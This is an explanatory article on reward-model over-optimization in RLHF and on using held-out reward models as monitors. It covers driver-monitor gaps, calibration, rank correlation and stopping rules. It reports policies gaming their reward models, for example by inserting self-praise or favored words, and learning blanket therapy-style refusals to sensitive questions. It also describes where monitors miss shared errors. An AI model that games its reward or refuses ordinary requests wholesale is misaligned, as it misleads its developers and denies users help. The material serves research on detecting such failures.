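# Held-out reward and dynamics models as monitors of over-optimization

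## Why an optimizer outruns the model it is trained against

In reinforcement learning, a system called a policy takes an action or writes a response and receives a number as its reward. Training then adjusts the policy to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The rules of a board game supply the reward, but no rule scores the helpfulness of an answer to a legal question, and a real robot learning to walk by trial and error would fall so many times that training would be too expensive. In such cases, engineers train a second neural network, called a proxy, to stand in for what they cannot write down or cannot afford to measure. What the proxy stands in for, such as human judgement of the answer or the distance the real robot walks, is called the true objective.

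Every proxy has errors, and a policy trained against it can raise its reward by producing outputs that the proxy scores too high. Researchers call it over-optimization when the proxy's score keeps rising while the true objective stalls or falls. This is hard to notice during training because engineers are watching the proxy's score, which has become misleading. One safeguard is to train several proxies for the same task, optimize against one, and check whether the others' scores also rise. How reliable this check is depends on where the proxies' errors come from.

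### Reward models and dynamics models

A reward model scores responses. To build one, a developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. The developer then takes a language model, replaces its output layer with one that produces a single number, and trains it to give the preferred response the higher number. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices. In the form used by Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

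$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(B) - r(A)}}$$

where *r* is the score. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training moves the scores toward values that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Scores from different reward models therefore can't be compared until someone puts the models on one scale, for instance by shifting each so that the untrained policy averages zero. Within one model, the formula predicts preferences from score differences, and experimenters can test those predictions. Bai and colleagues did this and found that reward models for helpfulness predicted actual preferences very well. The predictions were less accurate for pairs in which both responses scored high, and optimization pushes a policy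 toward high scores.

A dynamics model predicts the next state of the environment, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. Feeding each predicted state back in produces a simulated trajectory, or rollout, on which a policy can train without acting in the real environment. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and Goldblum, 2026) describes the leading methods of this type as training on rollouts scored by a learned reward model, so a single system may rely on learned proxies for both dynamics and reward. Training on rollouts requires fewer real trials, but the policy may learn behaviour that works only in the simulation (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

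### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The two common ways to optimize against a reward model are best-of-*n* selection and reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n* selection, the policy generates *n* responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest, which leaves the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning, usually with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), updates the policy in many small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely.

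Researchers measure how far either method has moved from the starting point with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained policy π and an initial policy π₀ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

the average, over responses that the trained policy writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each response has become. It is zero when nothing has changed and grows as the policy comes to favour responses that it would once have written rarely. For best-of-n a short formula gives the value directly, log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Choosing the best of 16 costs about 1.8 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10. Many developers also use KL as a brake and subtract a small multiple of it from the reward.

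A policy's KL can grow large through changes that don't affect quality, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. Reinforcement learning also requires far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in score, so KL values are comparable only between runs of the same method.

### Two reasons why the score is too high

Suppose three responses each have a true value of zero, and a proxy scores each with an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The proxy's score for any given response is right on average, but the highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so a developer who picks that response and believes its score will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With 1,000 such responses, the highest score averages about 3.2. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that, in general, anyone who takes unbiased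 estimates at face value and chooses the highest should expect the true value of that choice to be lower than its estimate.

When the candidates differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. According to the paper, on fresh selection data the winner's measured gain exceeds its true gain by (1 − *h*²)σκ on average, where σ is the spread of the measured gains, *h*² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. If half of the variance is noise, then on average half of the winner's apparent lead over the mean candidate is noise.

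Selection of this kind makes progress look larger than it is. With normally distributed errors, a higher proxy score still means a higher true value on average, but by less than the score suggests. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that when the errors have a heavier power-law tail than the goal itself, a higher score goes with a lower true value among the very highest scores.

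The other reason is that optimization moves outputs away from the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better throughout the comparisons, a reward model will learn to reward length and will keep doing so even when answers become too long for readers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the two effects to interpolation and extrapolation. The extrapolation failure is harder to foresee because the proxy works well until the policy's outputs move outside the training data.

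*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example. The benefit of a treatment rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 as the dose goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data spread evenly over all doses, has a slope of 99.5 and a typical error of about 6 points, which looks excellent. An optimizer that maximizes the fitted line chooses a dose of 1, where the predicted benefit is 99.5 and the true benefit is 0.

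Fresh data would not help, because a second line fitted to a new sample from the same source would be the same line, and the same dose would look best. Training a separate evaluation model on separate data removes the overstatement that comes from selecting on random noise, but not the overstatement that comes from a systematic bias in a thinly covered region. Bastani and colleagues also built a simulation of refugee placement in which no assignment of people to cities could beat a random one, yet standard model-based evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%.

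Dynamics models have the same problem, and it can build up over time because each prediction starts from the last predicted state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model can have low prediction error and still rank policies in the wrong order. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), on learning from a fixed set of recorded data, warns that policies can do substantially worse in reality than the model predicted, but this does not always happen. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, however, the returns of a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, were highly correlated between the learned model and the real environment, so the policy did not seem to be exploiting the model's errors.

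### The gold-model experiment

Researchers had noticed over-optimization of reward models for years but had not measured it carefully, because each measurement would have needed many new human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a frozen 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as ground truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding out a tenth for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

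The proxy's score went on climbing. The gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, two curves described the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α sets the early gain and β the rate at which that gain erodes. Gao et al. chose the best-of-n curve using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at 60,000. They attributed the β term mainly to the policy leaving the proxy's training data, since well-behaved noise alone could have slowed the rise in gold score but not reversed it. Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy started with a higher gold score but over-optimized by about the same amount.

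Because the gold model stands in for human judges, the experiment cannot capture the ways in which people's recorded choices differ from what they want. Gao and colleagues also cautioned that their gold and proxy models might be substantially correlated, which would limit how well the result carries over to human judges. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model, when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

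The 2022 work did not establish a clean law for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the training set from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL budget. Once *K* passes log *M*, further optimization brings no gain and risks a decline. Under this law, squaring the number of comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. The exact form of the law is less certain than the slow growth, because for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root.

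### Why fresh prompts do not expose it

Over-optimization resembles overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes them by what the engineer measures. An overfitted model scores worse on new data than on its training data under the same measure. In over-optimization, the policy's score improves on new prompts as well as old, but the measure no longer reflects what the designer wanted. Holding back some prompts therefore doesn't reveal the problem if the same reward model scores them. Detecting it requires a separate scorer that the policy was not trained against.

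Over-optimization of a policy can result from overfitting in its reward model. If the reward model overfits the comparisons it was trained on, the policy can exploit the resulting quirks. A second reward model trained on different data would probably not have the same quirks.

### The driver and the monitor

The driver is the proxy that supplies the policy's training signal. A monitor is another proxy for the same task that scores the policy's outputs but supplies no training signal. The driver-monitor gap is the driver's score minus the monitor's score on the same outputs, once both are on a common scale. Each proxy's error on an output has a shared part, common to all the proxies, and a model-specific part, which the others don't have. The shared part cancels in the subtraction, so the gap can reflect only model-specific error.

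The most modest use of a monitor is diagnosis. While the driver's and monitor's scores rise together, the gains are probably not specific to the driver's training. When the scores separate, some of the driver's gains no longer carry over to the monitor. Bai and colleagues used a monitor this way in 2022, with two reward models, each trained on half of the comparison data. They regarded human comparison of successive versions of the policy as the more rigorous test, but it is slow and expensive. Measurements like this, from outside the set of models, are anchors, and a monitor is useful for tracking the policy between them.

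Engineers can also use the monitor to decide when to stop training. The policy worth keeping is the one at the peak of the gold model's curve, but outside a synthetic experiment nobody can see that peak during training. A stopping rule uses the monitor to estimate where the peak lies, and ends the run when the monitor's score levels off or the gap passes some limit.

Some researchers feed the disagreement among reward models back into the objective. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained five reward models for the same task (an ensemble) and rewarded the policy with a cautious combination of their scores. One version used the lowest score. Another used the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the scores, so a response received less reward when the models disagreed. Both versions use every model in the training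 signal, so none of them is still a monitor.

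## Training one reward model to optimize and another to check

A developer who wants a monitor usually has to build it from the comparison data already in hand. The simplest method borrows from ordinary machine learning, where engineers hold back part of the data to test a model on examples it has not seen. Here they use the held-back comparisons to train a second reward model. The comparisons alone would not be enough, because the trained policy will write new responses that nobody has judged. The procedure has four steps:

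1. Divide the human comparisons at random into two halves that have no comparison in common. Comparisons from one conversation should go into the same half, or both models will learn from much of the same text.
2. Train one reward model on each half with the same settings, and shift the scores so that both models give the same average on a common set of responses.
3. Optimize the policy against the first model, the driver, and save a copy of the policy (a checkpoint) at regular intervals. The second model, the monitor, takes no part in training.
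4. Have every checkpoint answer a fixed set of prompts that the policy never trained on. Score the answers with both models and plot the two averages against the amount of training.

Splitting the comparisons evenly leaves the reward model being optimized with half as many to learn from. The loss is small when data is plentiful. Under the law that Aouad and colleagues fitted, going from 300,000 comparisons to 150,000 lowers the best achievable gain by about 3%. But a team that splits 3,000 comparisons may end up with two useless models, because each half falls below the roughly 2,000 that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance.

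### The Anthropic experiment of 2022

Bai and colleagues ran this experiment on their "static" dataset, the comparisons collected before they began retraining their models weekly. They called the driver the "train PM" and the monitor the "test PM", where PM stands for preference model, their term for a reward model. The split affected only the last stage of the preference models' training. Before that, every model had learned to predict general text and then trained on comparisons made from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

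They built preference models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and trained policies in the same seven sizes. In the first series, all seven policies trained against a 52-billion-parameter driver. In the second, each policy trained against a driver of its own size. Monitors of all seven sizes scored every policy throughout training, which gave 49 pairings of policy and monitor in each series. The two series let the researchers compare policies of the same size that differed only in the size of their driver.

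These runs limited responses to 32 tokens, compared with 128 in the paper's other runs. The experiment therefore gives little information about policies that exploit a reward model's preference for long answers, a common weakness of reward models.

In every case, the driver and the monitor gave similar average scores at first, but later the monitor's average was lower. Bai and colleagues found that the two agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. They concluded that a driver becomes easier to exploit as the policy's score rises. The monitor did not share all of the driver's mistakes because it had learned from other comparisons.

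A lower score from the monitor than from the driver doesn't necessarily mean that the policy was getting worse, since the monitor's score may still be rising, only more slowly. The experiment scored these policies only with preference models, without crowdworker ratings, so the 150,000 mark shows where the two models' scores began to diverge but not where quality peaked.

Larger reward models worked better, both as drivers and as monitors. Policies trained against small drivers eventually got poor scores from the 52-billion-parameter monitor. Bai and colleagues also compared the monitors' scores for the seven policies after 200,000 samples, and found that larger monitors gave more widely separated scores. A difference in score corresponds to a predicted preference, so the small monitors predicted that people would have weaker preferences between the policies. Presumably a small monitor would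 also be slower to show a decline.

The results are less reliable for small policies than for large ones. Almost all of the comparisons came from crowdworkers talking to 52-billion-parameter models, so a small policy's text is unlike most of the preference models' training data. Some of the runs became so unstable that the researchers stopped them early.

Bai and colleagues also noticed that the score from the reward model being optimized rose almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. They hoped such regularities would help engineers detect unexpected behaviour. However, the relation involves only that reward model's score, which can keep rising after quality has begun to fall.

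### Mistakes that both halves contain

The researchers did not consider their experiment conclusive, because the train PM and the test PM might fail in the same places. A random split gives the two models different comparisons, but the same crowdworkers made both sets, following the same instructions and judging responses from the same language models. Any flaw in how the data was produced will be present in both halves.

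The same paper contains an example of such a flaw from an earlier stage of the project. Many of the trained policies had begun to give the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, such as advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to the harmlessness data, which crowdworkers produced by trying to provoke the model and then picking the *more* harmful of two responses. The comparisons therefore contained many examples of what to avoid but little about how to answer a difficult request well. A blanket refusal was easy to learn and earned a very high score.

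A monitor trained on the other half of these comparisons would have lacked the same information, so there is little reason to think it would have scored the therapy replies any lower. The paper's evidence came instead from comparing the policy's scores with those of the responses in the comparison data. The policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the data, while its helpfulness scores were still well inside the range. This check needs only one reward model, and it can warn developers that the policy has reached a region where data are sparse. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

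### What crowdworkers said about the scores

Bai and colleagues did collect human ratings of checkpoints, but for a different model, their final "online" policy. Its preference model had trained on all of their data, with no half held back. The comparison is therefore between people and the preference model that the policy was optimized against, and it shows how far scores on fixed prompts can differ from human judgement.

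Each crowdworker talked with two checkpoints at once, choosing between their two responses at every turn before continuing. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, on which one point of preference-model score equals about 174 rating points. They also converted the scores that the preference model had given the checkpoints on held-out prompts during training into Elo ratings. These predicted ratings were much higher than the ones from the crowdworkers' choices.

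They considered three explanations:

- The conversations were different. On held-out prompts, the policy writes one response at the end of a conversation that other models had generated earlier. With crowdworkers, the checkpoints under test write every turn.
- Scores may not add up. If people prefer A to B by two points and B to C by two points, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by four, or 98% of the time. The real preference is probably weaker.
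- The preference model may simply be wrong about the policy's responses.

To separate these, the researchers had the preference model score the crowdworkers' actual conversations. They also had it pick a winner from each pair of responses in those conversations, and computed Elo ratings from its picks as though they were human votes. The two methods gave similar results, so adding up scores was not an important source of error. Both results differed considerably from the original prediction, which means the change in conversations accounted for much of the discrepancy. The rest is consistent with real mistakes by the preference model.

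This matters for the fourth step of the procedure. Two reward models that score the same answers to the same old prompts can agree perfectly while both overestimate how well the policy behaves in a live conversation. The gap between their scores would not widen, because neither scores the conversations that went differently. Adding prompts from recent conversations with the current policy would reduce this problem but would make scores from different dates harder to compare.

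### The same test with best-of-n

The check does not require reinforcement learning. In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) ran it with best-of-n selection, which is much easier to repeat. They sampled 20,000 data points from each of two public datasets, HH-RLHF (helpfulness data from Bai and colleagues) and SHP (Stanford Human Preferences, in which people wrote the responses).

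The researchers trained two preference models, A and B, on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and put their scores on the same scale. A language model with 780 million parameters then generated 256 responses to each of 100 held-out prompts. For each *n*, the researchers kept the response that A scored highest among *n* responses and recorded both models' scores for it. Because responses were selected by A's score, that score should normally be higher than B's, and the gap should grow with *n*. At *n* = 256, the selection amounts to a KL divergence of about 4.5 nats. Swapping the roles of A and B did not change the results.

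Go and colleagues used the test to compare two kinds of preference model. The standard kind was a 3-billion-parameter language model that outputs a single number. In the kind they proposed, a language model rates each response on 13 features, such as factuality and readability, and a simple statistical model combines these ratings and the response's length using 14 fitted weights. The scores of the standard models diverged considerably more as *n* grew. The feature-based models stayed close even at *n* = 256, and they needed only about 500 comparisons to become consistent with each other.

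The feature-based models A and B agree partly because they receive the same ratings from the same language model and differ only in 14 weights. If the language model rates confident nonsense as factual, A and B will both reward it, and the gap between them will stay small.

A small gap therefore needs support from outside the pair, and this one had some. In a gold-model experiment like that of Gao and colleagues, the gold and proxy scores began to diverge later for the feature-based models than for the standard ones. Go and colleagues also asked Claude 2, a language model that had not rated any features, to compare each reward model's choice from 16 responses with a random one from the same set. On HH-RLHF, Claude 2 preferred the standard model's choice 59% of the time. It preferred the feature-based model's choice 74% of the time when the 3-billion-parameter language model rated the features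 and 81% when GPT-3.5 did. On SHP, the smaller feature-based model had almost no advantage over the standard one (58% against 56%, with standard errors of about four points).

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, repeated the test with features that a language model generated. They ran it separately on HH-RLHF and SHP, each time training A and B on different parts of the same dataset. On SHP, the generated features gave a smaller gap than the 14 features that Go and colleagues wrote by hand. On HH-RLHF, the gaps were about equal.

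It is hard to judge a model's quality from the gap. The gap measures how much the model's scores depend on which comparisons it was trained on, and a model that has learned very little can be extremely stable. On SHP, the most consistent pair of models used only five features and was also the least accurate, predicting people's choices correctly 61.9% of the time, against 67.9% for models with 50 features. Bravansky and colleagues suspect that the preferences in SHP vary so much that models with more features fit noise. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the response selected by the five-feature model beat a random one 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the 50-feature model and 68.5% for the 14-feature model, which did best.

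### Checks that developers have reported

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of openly released language models, describes a version of this check. Meta's engineers trained five successive versions of the chat model with human feedback, gathering new comparisons along the way. To choose among candidates for each version, they first looked at whether scores from their latest reward models had improved, and they used human ratings only to confirm the major versions. Because a measure tends to become unreliable once it is a target, they also scored the models with "a more general reward", trained on a variety of open-source comparison datasets. They had not yet seen the two sets of scores diverge.

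A second reward model from a different source is in one respect a harder test than one trained on a random half of the same data, because it should not share the habits of Meta's own annotators. But the sources overlapped, since the drivers had trained on a mixture of Meta's comparisons and open-source ones. The engineers chose the mixture partly because they hoped it would make the drivers harder to exploit. The passage gives no scores for the second model or information on how often the engineers consulted it. It is therefore weak evidence that the drivers were sound, although it shows that a large developer considered the check worth running.

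Reward models of this kind are also not very accurate on individual responses. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 63% of test pairs from the company's helpfulness data, and on 81% of the pairs where annotators had rated one response significantly better. A difference between driver and monitor on a single answer therefore means little, so the check has to rely on averages over hundreds of prompts or more. Averaging removes random errors but not biases that recur across prompts.

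Meta's engineers found that their reward models favored the policies trained on them. When GPT-4 compared Llama 2-Chat with ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat's win rate was lower than under Meta's reward models, though still above 60% for the latest version. GPT-4 was not a neutral judge either, since OpenAI had built both GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

Meta suggested that repeated updates to the models might be preventing divergence. Bai and colleagues had proposed the same remedy a year earlier. They believed that preference models fail at high scores because few comparisons involve very good responses, so they used their best policy to collect new comparisons and retrained both the preference model and the policy. In a controlled test, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came entirely from early models, and the other contained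 equal parts from early models, best-of-n selection and the retrained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This supports the claim that fresh comparisons improve the policy, but it does not test whether they keep the reward model being optimized in agreement with the one used to check it.

A small search for developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 found none that describes using a second reward model, trained on held-back comparisons, to follow a policy through training. The closest was *Rufus-Air* (2026), a detailed public recipe for turning a base language model into an assistant. Most of its training stages take their reward from programs that check the result, such as unit tests. Training against a learned reward model, an openly available one with 8 billion parameters, comes last to limit how long the policy can exploit it. Every five steps, the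 developers used this same reward model to score the policy's responses to prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended questions. They called this an external diagnostic, but only the prompts were external, so the check could not reveal whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward model.

In the developers' preliminary runs on prompts from another dataset, HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. Only benchmarks separate from the reward model revealed the decline. For the final run, the developers reported that win rates on Arena-Hard v2, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, rose from 83% to 89% on hard prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. Scores on the mathematics and instruction-following benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. These results are good evidence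 that the stage helped overall, but win rates from before and after the stage don't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better than the one released.

Research papers from the same period do keep a separate scorer, though it is often a general-purpose model with grading instructions. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large vision-language model grades the policy's responses only at evaluation time, to keep its assessment independent of the training reward. It scores the trained policy and a baseline model from 0 to 10 on the same questions. The researchers report the average difference and the share of questions on which the trained policy did worse, because an average gain can hide many individual losses. Another measure covers only the responses that the training reward scored above the baseline's.

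According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the usual method is to compare the mean scores of a proxy and a gold model on held-out prompts. This can miss disagreement about the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. The researchers therefore used both models to score the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps, and compared the full distributions of scores.

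## Turning several scores into a warning or a stopping rule

Scores from two reward models can diverge for reasons unrelated to over-optimization. Training on comparisons does not determine a reward model's zero point or unit, so engineers have to put the driver and the monitor on a common scale before they can interpret a gap between their scores.

### Giving two reward models the same scale

A reward model's zero is arbitrary because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on score differences. The two responses in a comparison always answer the same prompt, so the zero can even differ from one prompt to the next. If a reward function *r* fits the comparisons, then so does

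$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)$$

where *y* is a response and *C*(*x*) is a constant that can be different for every prompt *x*. Two models trained on the same comparisons can end up with different constants, so a raw score of 2 from one and −1 from the other may mean the same thing.

The unit of the score also varies between reward models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model of noisy preferences and shows that the formula fixes the scale of the noise at one. A point therefore measures quality relative to the noise in the comparisons. If annotators pick the better of two responses 88% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will score the responses two points apart. If less careful annotators pick it 73% of the time, the difference will be one point. A weak reward model also tends to give a narrower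 range of scores, because it predicts people's choices less confidently. When the driver's scale is twice as wide as the monitor's, a gap opens between their scores as soon as the policy improves, even if the two models rank every response identically.

Bai and colleagues subtracted from each preference model's scores its mean on a held-out set of several thousand samples, but they did not rescale the scores. Subtracting a single number can't remove constants that vary by prompt, but if every checkpoint answers the same prompts, those constants cancel when the checkpoints' mean scores are compared. Not rescaling does little harm when the driver and monitor are the same size and were trained on random halves of one dataset. It matters more when the monitor is much smaller or comes from a different source.

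Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, a study from Google, removed the per-prompt constants during training. They wanted to combine several reward models by taking the median or minimum score, and a minimum is meaningless if one model happens to score every response to a prompt five points lower than the others. Their remedy was a penalty on the sum of the two scores in each comparison. As a loss to minimize, it is

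$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y^- \prec y^+ \mid x)\right] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(r(x, y^+) + r(x, y^-)\right)^2\right]$$

where *y*⁺ is the response that people preferred, *y*⁻ is the one they rejected, and η is a small positive number. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. (The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign beside the log-likelihood, which training maximizes, so the sign only works if the whole expression is a loss.) Adding a constant *C* to both scores changes their sum by 2*C*, so the penalty favors the constant that makes the two scores add up to zero. It leaves the difference between them free, and the difference is what encodes the preference. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't need the penalty because they have no free constant.

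Standardizing the scores corrects both the zero and the unit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write it as

$$r_j(x, y) = \frac{s_j(x, y) - \mu_j}{\tau_j}$$

where *s*ⱼ is the raw score from model *j*, and μⱼ and τⱼ are typically the mean and standard deviation of its scores on a calibration set. That set must not overlap with the data used for training, optimization or final evaluation. To take an invented case, a driver with mean 2 and standard deviation 1.5 gives a response 5, and a monitor with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.5 gives it 0. The raw scores differ by five points, but both models place the response two standard deviations above their average.

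Afrin and Shihab note that this correction still leaves each model with its own offsets on individual prompts. Converting the scores to ranks does not justify adding or averaging them across models either, because a rank shows the order of two responses but not the distance between them. When raw scores carry no reliable information about distance, Afrin and Shihab recommend learning the conversion against a common target, for instance by fitting a non-decreasing curve. Standardizing also gives a monitor that has learned almost nothing the same spread of scores as a good one, so one standard deviation on the weak monitor's scale may correspond to a very small difference in quality.

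### Four signals and their blind spots

The driver-monitor gap misses any error that the two models share. It also depends on calibration more than the other signals do, because a wrong unit can create or hide a gap.

The gap between the driver's and monitor's scores can widen while the policy is still improving. Suppose the true quality of responses and the driver's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation one, and the monitor's errors are independent of the driver's. On average, the best of 10 responses by the driver's score gets 2.2 from the driver and 1.1 from the monitor, and its true quality is 1.1. For the best of 100, the figures are 3.5, 1.8 and 1.8. Both the gap and the true quality have grown from 1.1 to 1.8, so stopping at the first sign of a gap would have missed the later improvement.

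The same thing happens with real policies. The preference model overestimated the progress of Bai and colleagues' online policy, but crowdworkers' ratings of successive checkpoints still rose significantly during training.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied gaps with a known cause. A 27-billion-parameter language model graded responses against written criteria. The driver's score was this grade plus 0.5 for any response with a planted feature, such as self-praise. The reference was the grade alone, so the gap came only from the bonus and not from the grader's mistakes.

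In six of eight runs the policy found the bonus, and the driver's score kept climbing while the grade leveled off or fell. Three of the six runs used HealthBench, a set of medical questions, on which the untrained policy scored 42.8 and a policy trained without any bonus scored 47.4. The policy that learned to insert favored words finished at 44.4, the one that learned a particular tone at 43.2, and the one that learned to praise itself at 36.1. All three runs showed a clear gap, although the first policy ended slightly better than the untrained one, the second about the same and the third much worse.

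A fall in the monitor's own score is stronger evidence for stopping than a gap between it and the training score. A gap can appear when both scores are rising at different speeds, whereas a fall means that a model outside the training signal scores recent responses lower than earlier ones. Detecting a fall also needs no common scale, because it compares one model's scores at different times. However, the fall comes only after quality has dropped by the monitor's measure, and it may never come if the policy is exploiting an error that the monitor shares with the training reward model.

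Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to convergence under progressively weaker KL penalties, then scored them with a larger reward model that had learned from the same comparisons as the training reward models. In some cases, most often when the policy was trained against a single reward model, the larger model's score fell even as the training objective improved. These declines appeared more often when the judge was a language model that had never seen the comparisons and was asked which response was better. The score from a monitor trained on the same data as the training reward model can therefore keep rising after an outside judge has begun to prefer earlier policies. A monitor can also give a false alarm if the policy improves in a way that the monitor's training data didn't cover.

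Rank correlation measures whether two models put responses in the same order. At each checkpoint the policy writes several responses to every prompt, both models rank them, and Spearman's formula compares the ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

where *m* is the number of responses and *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of response *i*. If the driver ranks five responses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the monitor ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders average about 0. Constants and units have no effect on it. Eisenstein and colleagues calculated it every 2,000 training steps from five responses per prompt and found that, on average, it fell during training.

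A falling rank correlation shows that the models increasingly disagree about which of the policy's responses is best, and so about the direction training should take. It can't show whether the responses as a group are getting better or worse. If the policy uses the same trick in every response to a prompt, the driver may raise all five scores while both models keep the responses in the same order. The correlation can also fall for a harmless reason. Bai and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied. When five responses are nearly equal in quality, small scoring errors can reorder them.

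The correlation should also be computed within each prompt and then averaged. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. In that audit, pooled correlations badly overstated how useful a judge was for choosing among responses to one prompt, because they mostly reflected differences between prompts.

With two or more monitors, engineers can also measure the spread of their scores for each response. Afrin and Shihab define it as the average squared distance from the monitors' mean. A rising spread suggests that the policy's responses have become unfamiliar enough for the monitors' separate errors to show. The spread can't distinguish an overrated response from an underrated one, and an error common to all the monitors adds nothing to it. Leftover per-prompt offsets inflate it even when the monitors would rank the responses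 identically. A common simplification is to count votes. For example, one rule for learned dynamics models continues training only while about 70% of the models predict an improvement.

All these figures are averages, which can hide a small group of badly overrated responses. Some researchers therefore also report an exploitation rate based on individual responses.

### An invented run with five checkpoints

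The numbers in this table are made up. Both models' scores are on the same scale, and each of the monitor's means has a standard error of 0.1.

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Monitor | 0 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

With a gap threshold of 0.5, the warning comes at checkpoint 4. If the driver's means are as noisy as the monitor's, the gap has a standard error of about 0.14, so a gap of 0.9 is almost three standard errors above the threshold. But the monitor's score is still rising at checkpoint 4 and first falls at checkpoint 5, so stopping at the warning would mean stopping at the policy's best checkpoint by the monitor's measure.

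The peak itself is uncertain. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, a change between two of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$$

The rise from 1.5 to 1.6 is only 0.7 standard errors, so the monitor can't show whether checkpoint 4 is better than checkpoint 3. The fall from 1.6 to 1.3 is 2.1 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a single comparison would show a drop this large less than 2% of the time. This figure slightly overstates the evidence, because checkpoint 4 was chosen as the point of comparison for having the highest score, and the highest of several noisy scores is probably too high. Measured from checkpoint 3, the drop is 0.2, or 1.4 standard errors.

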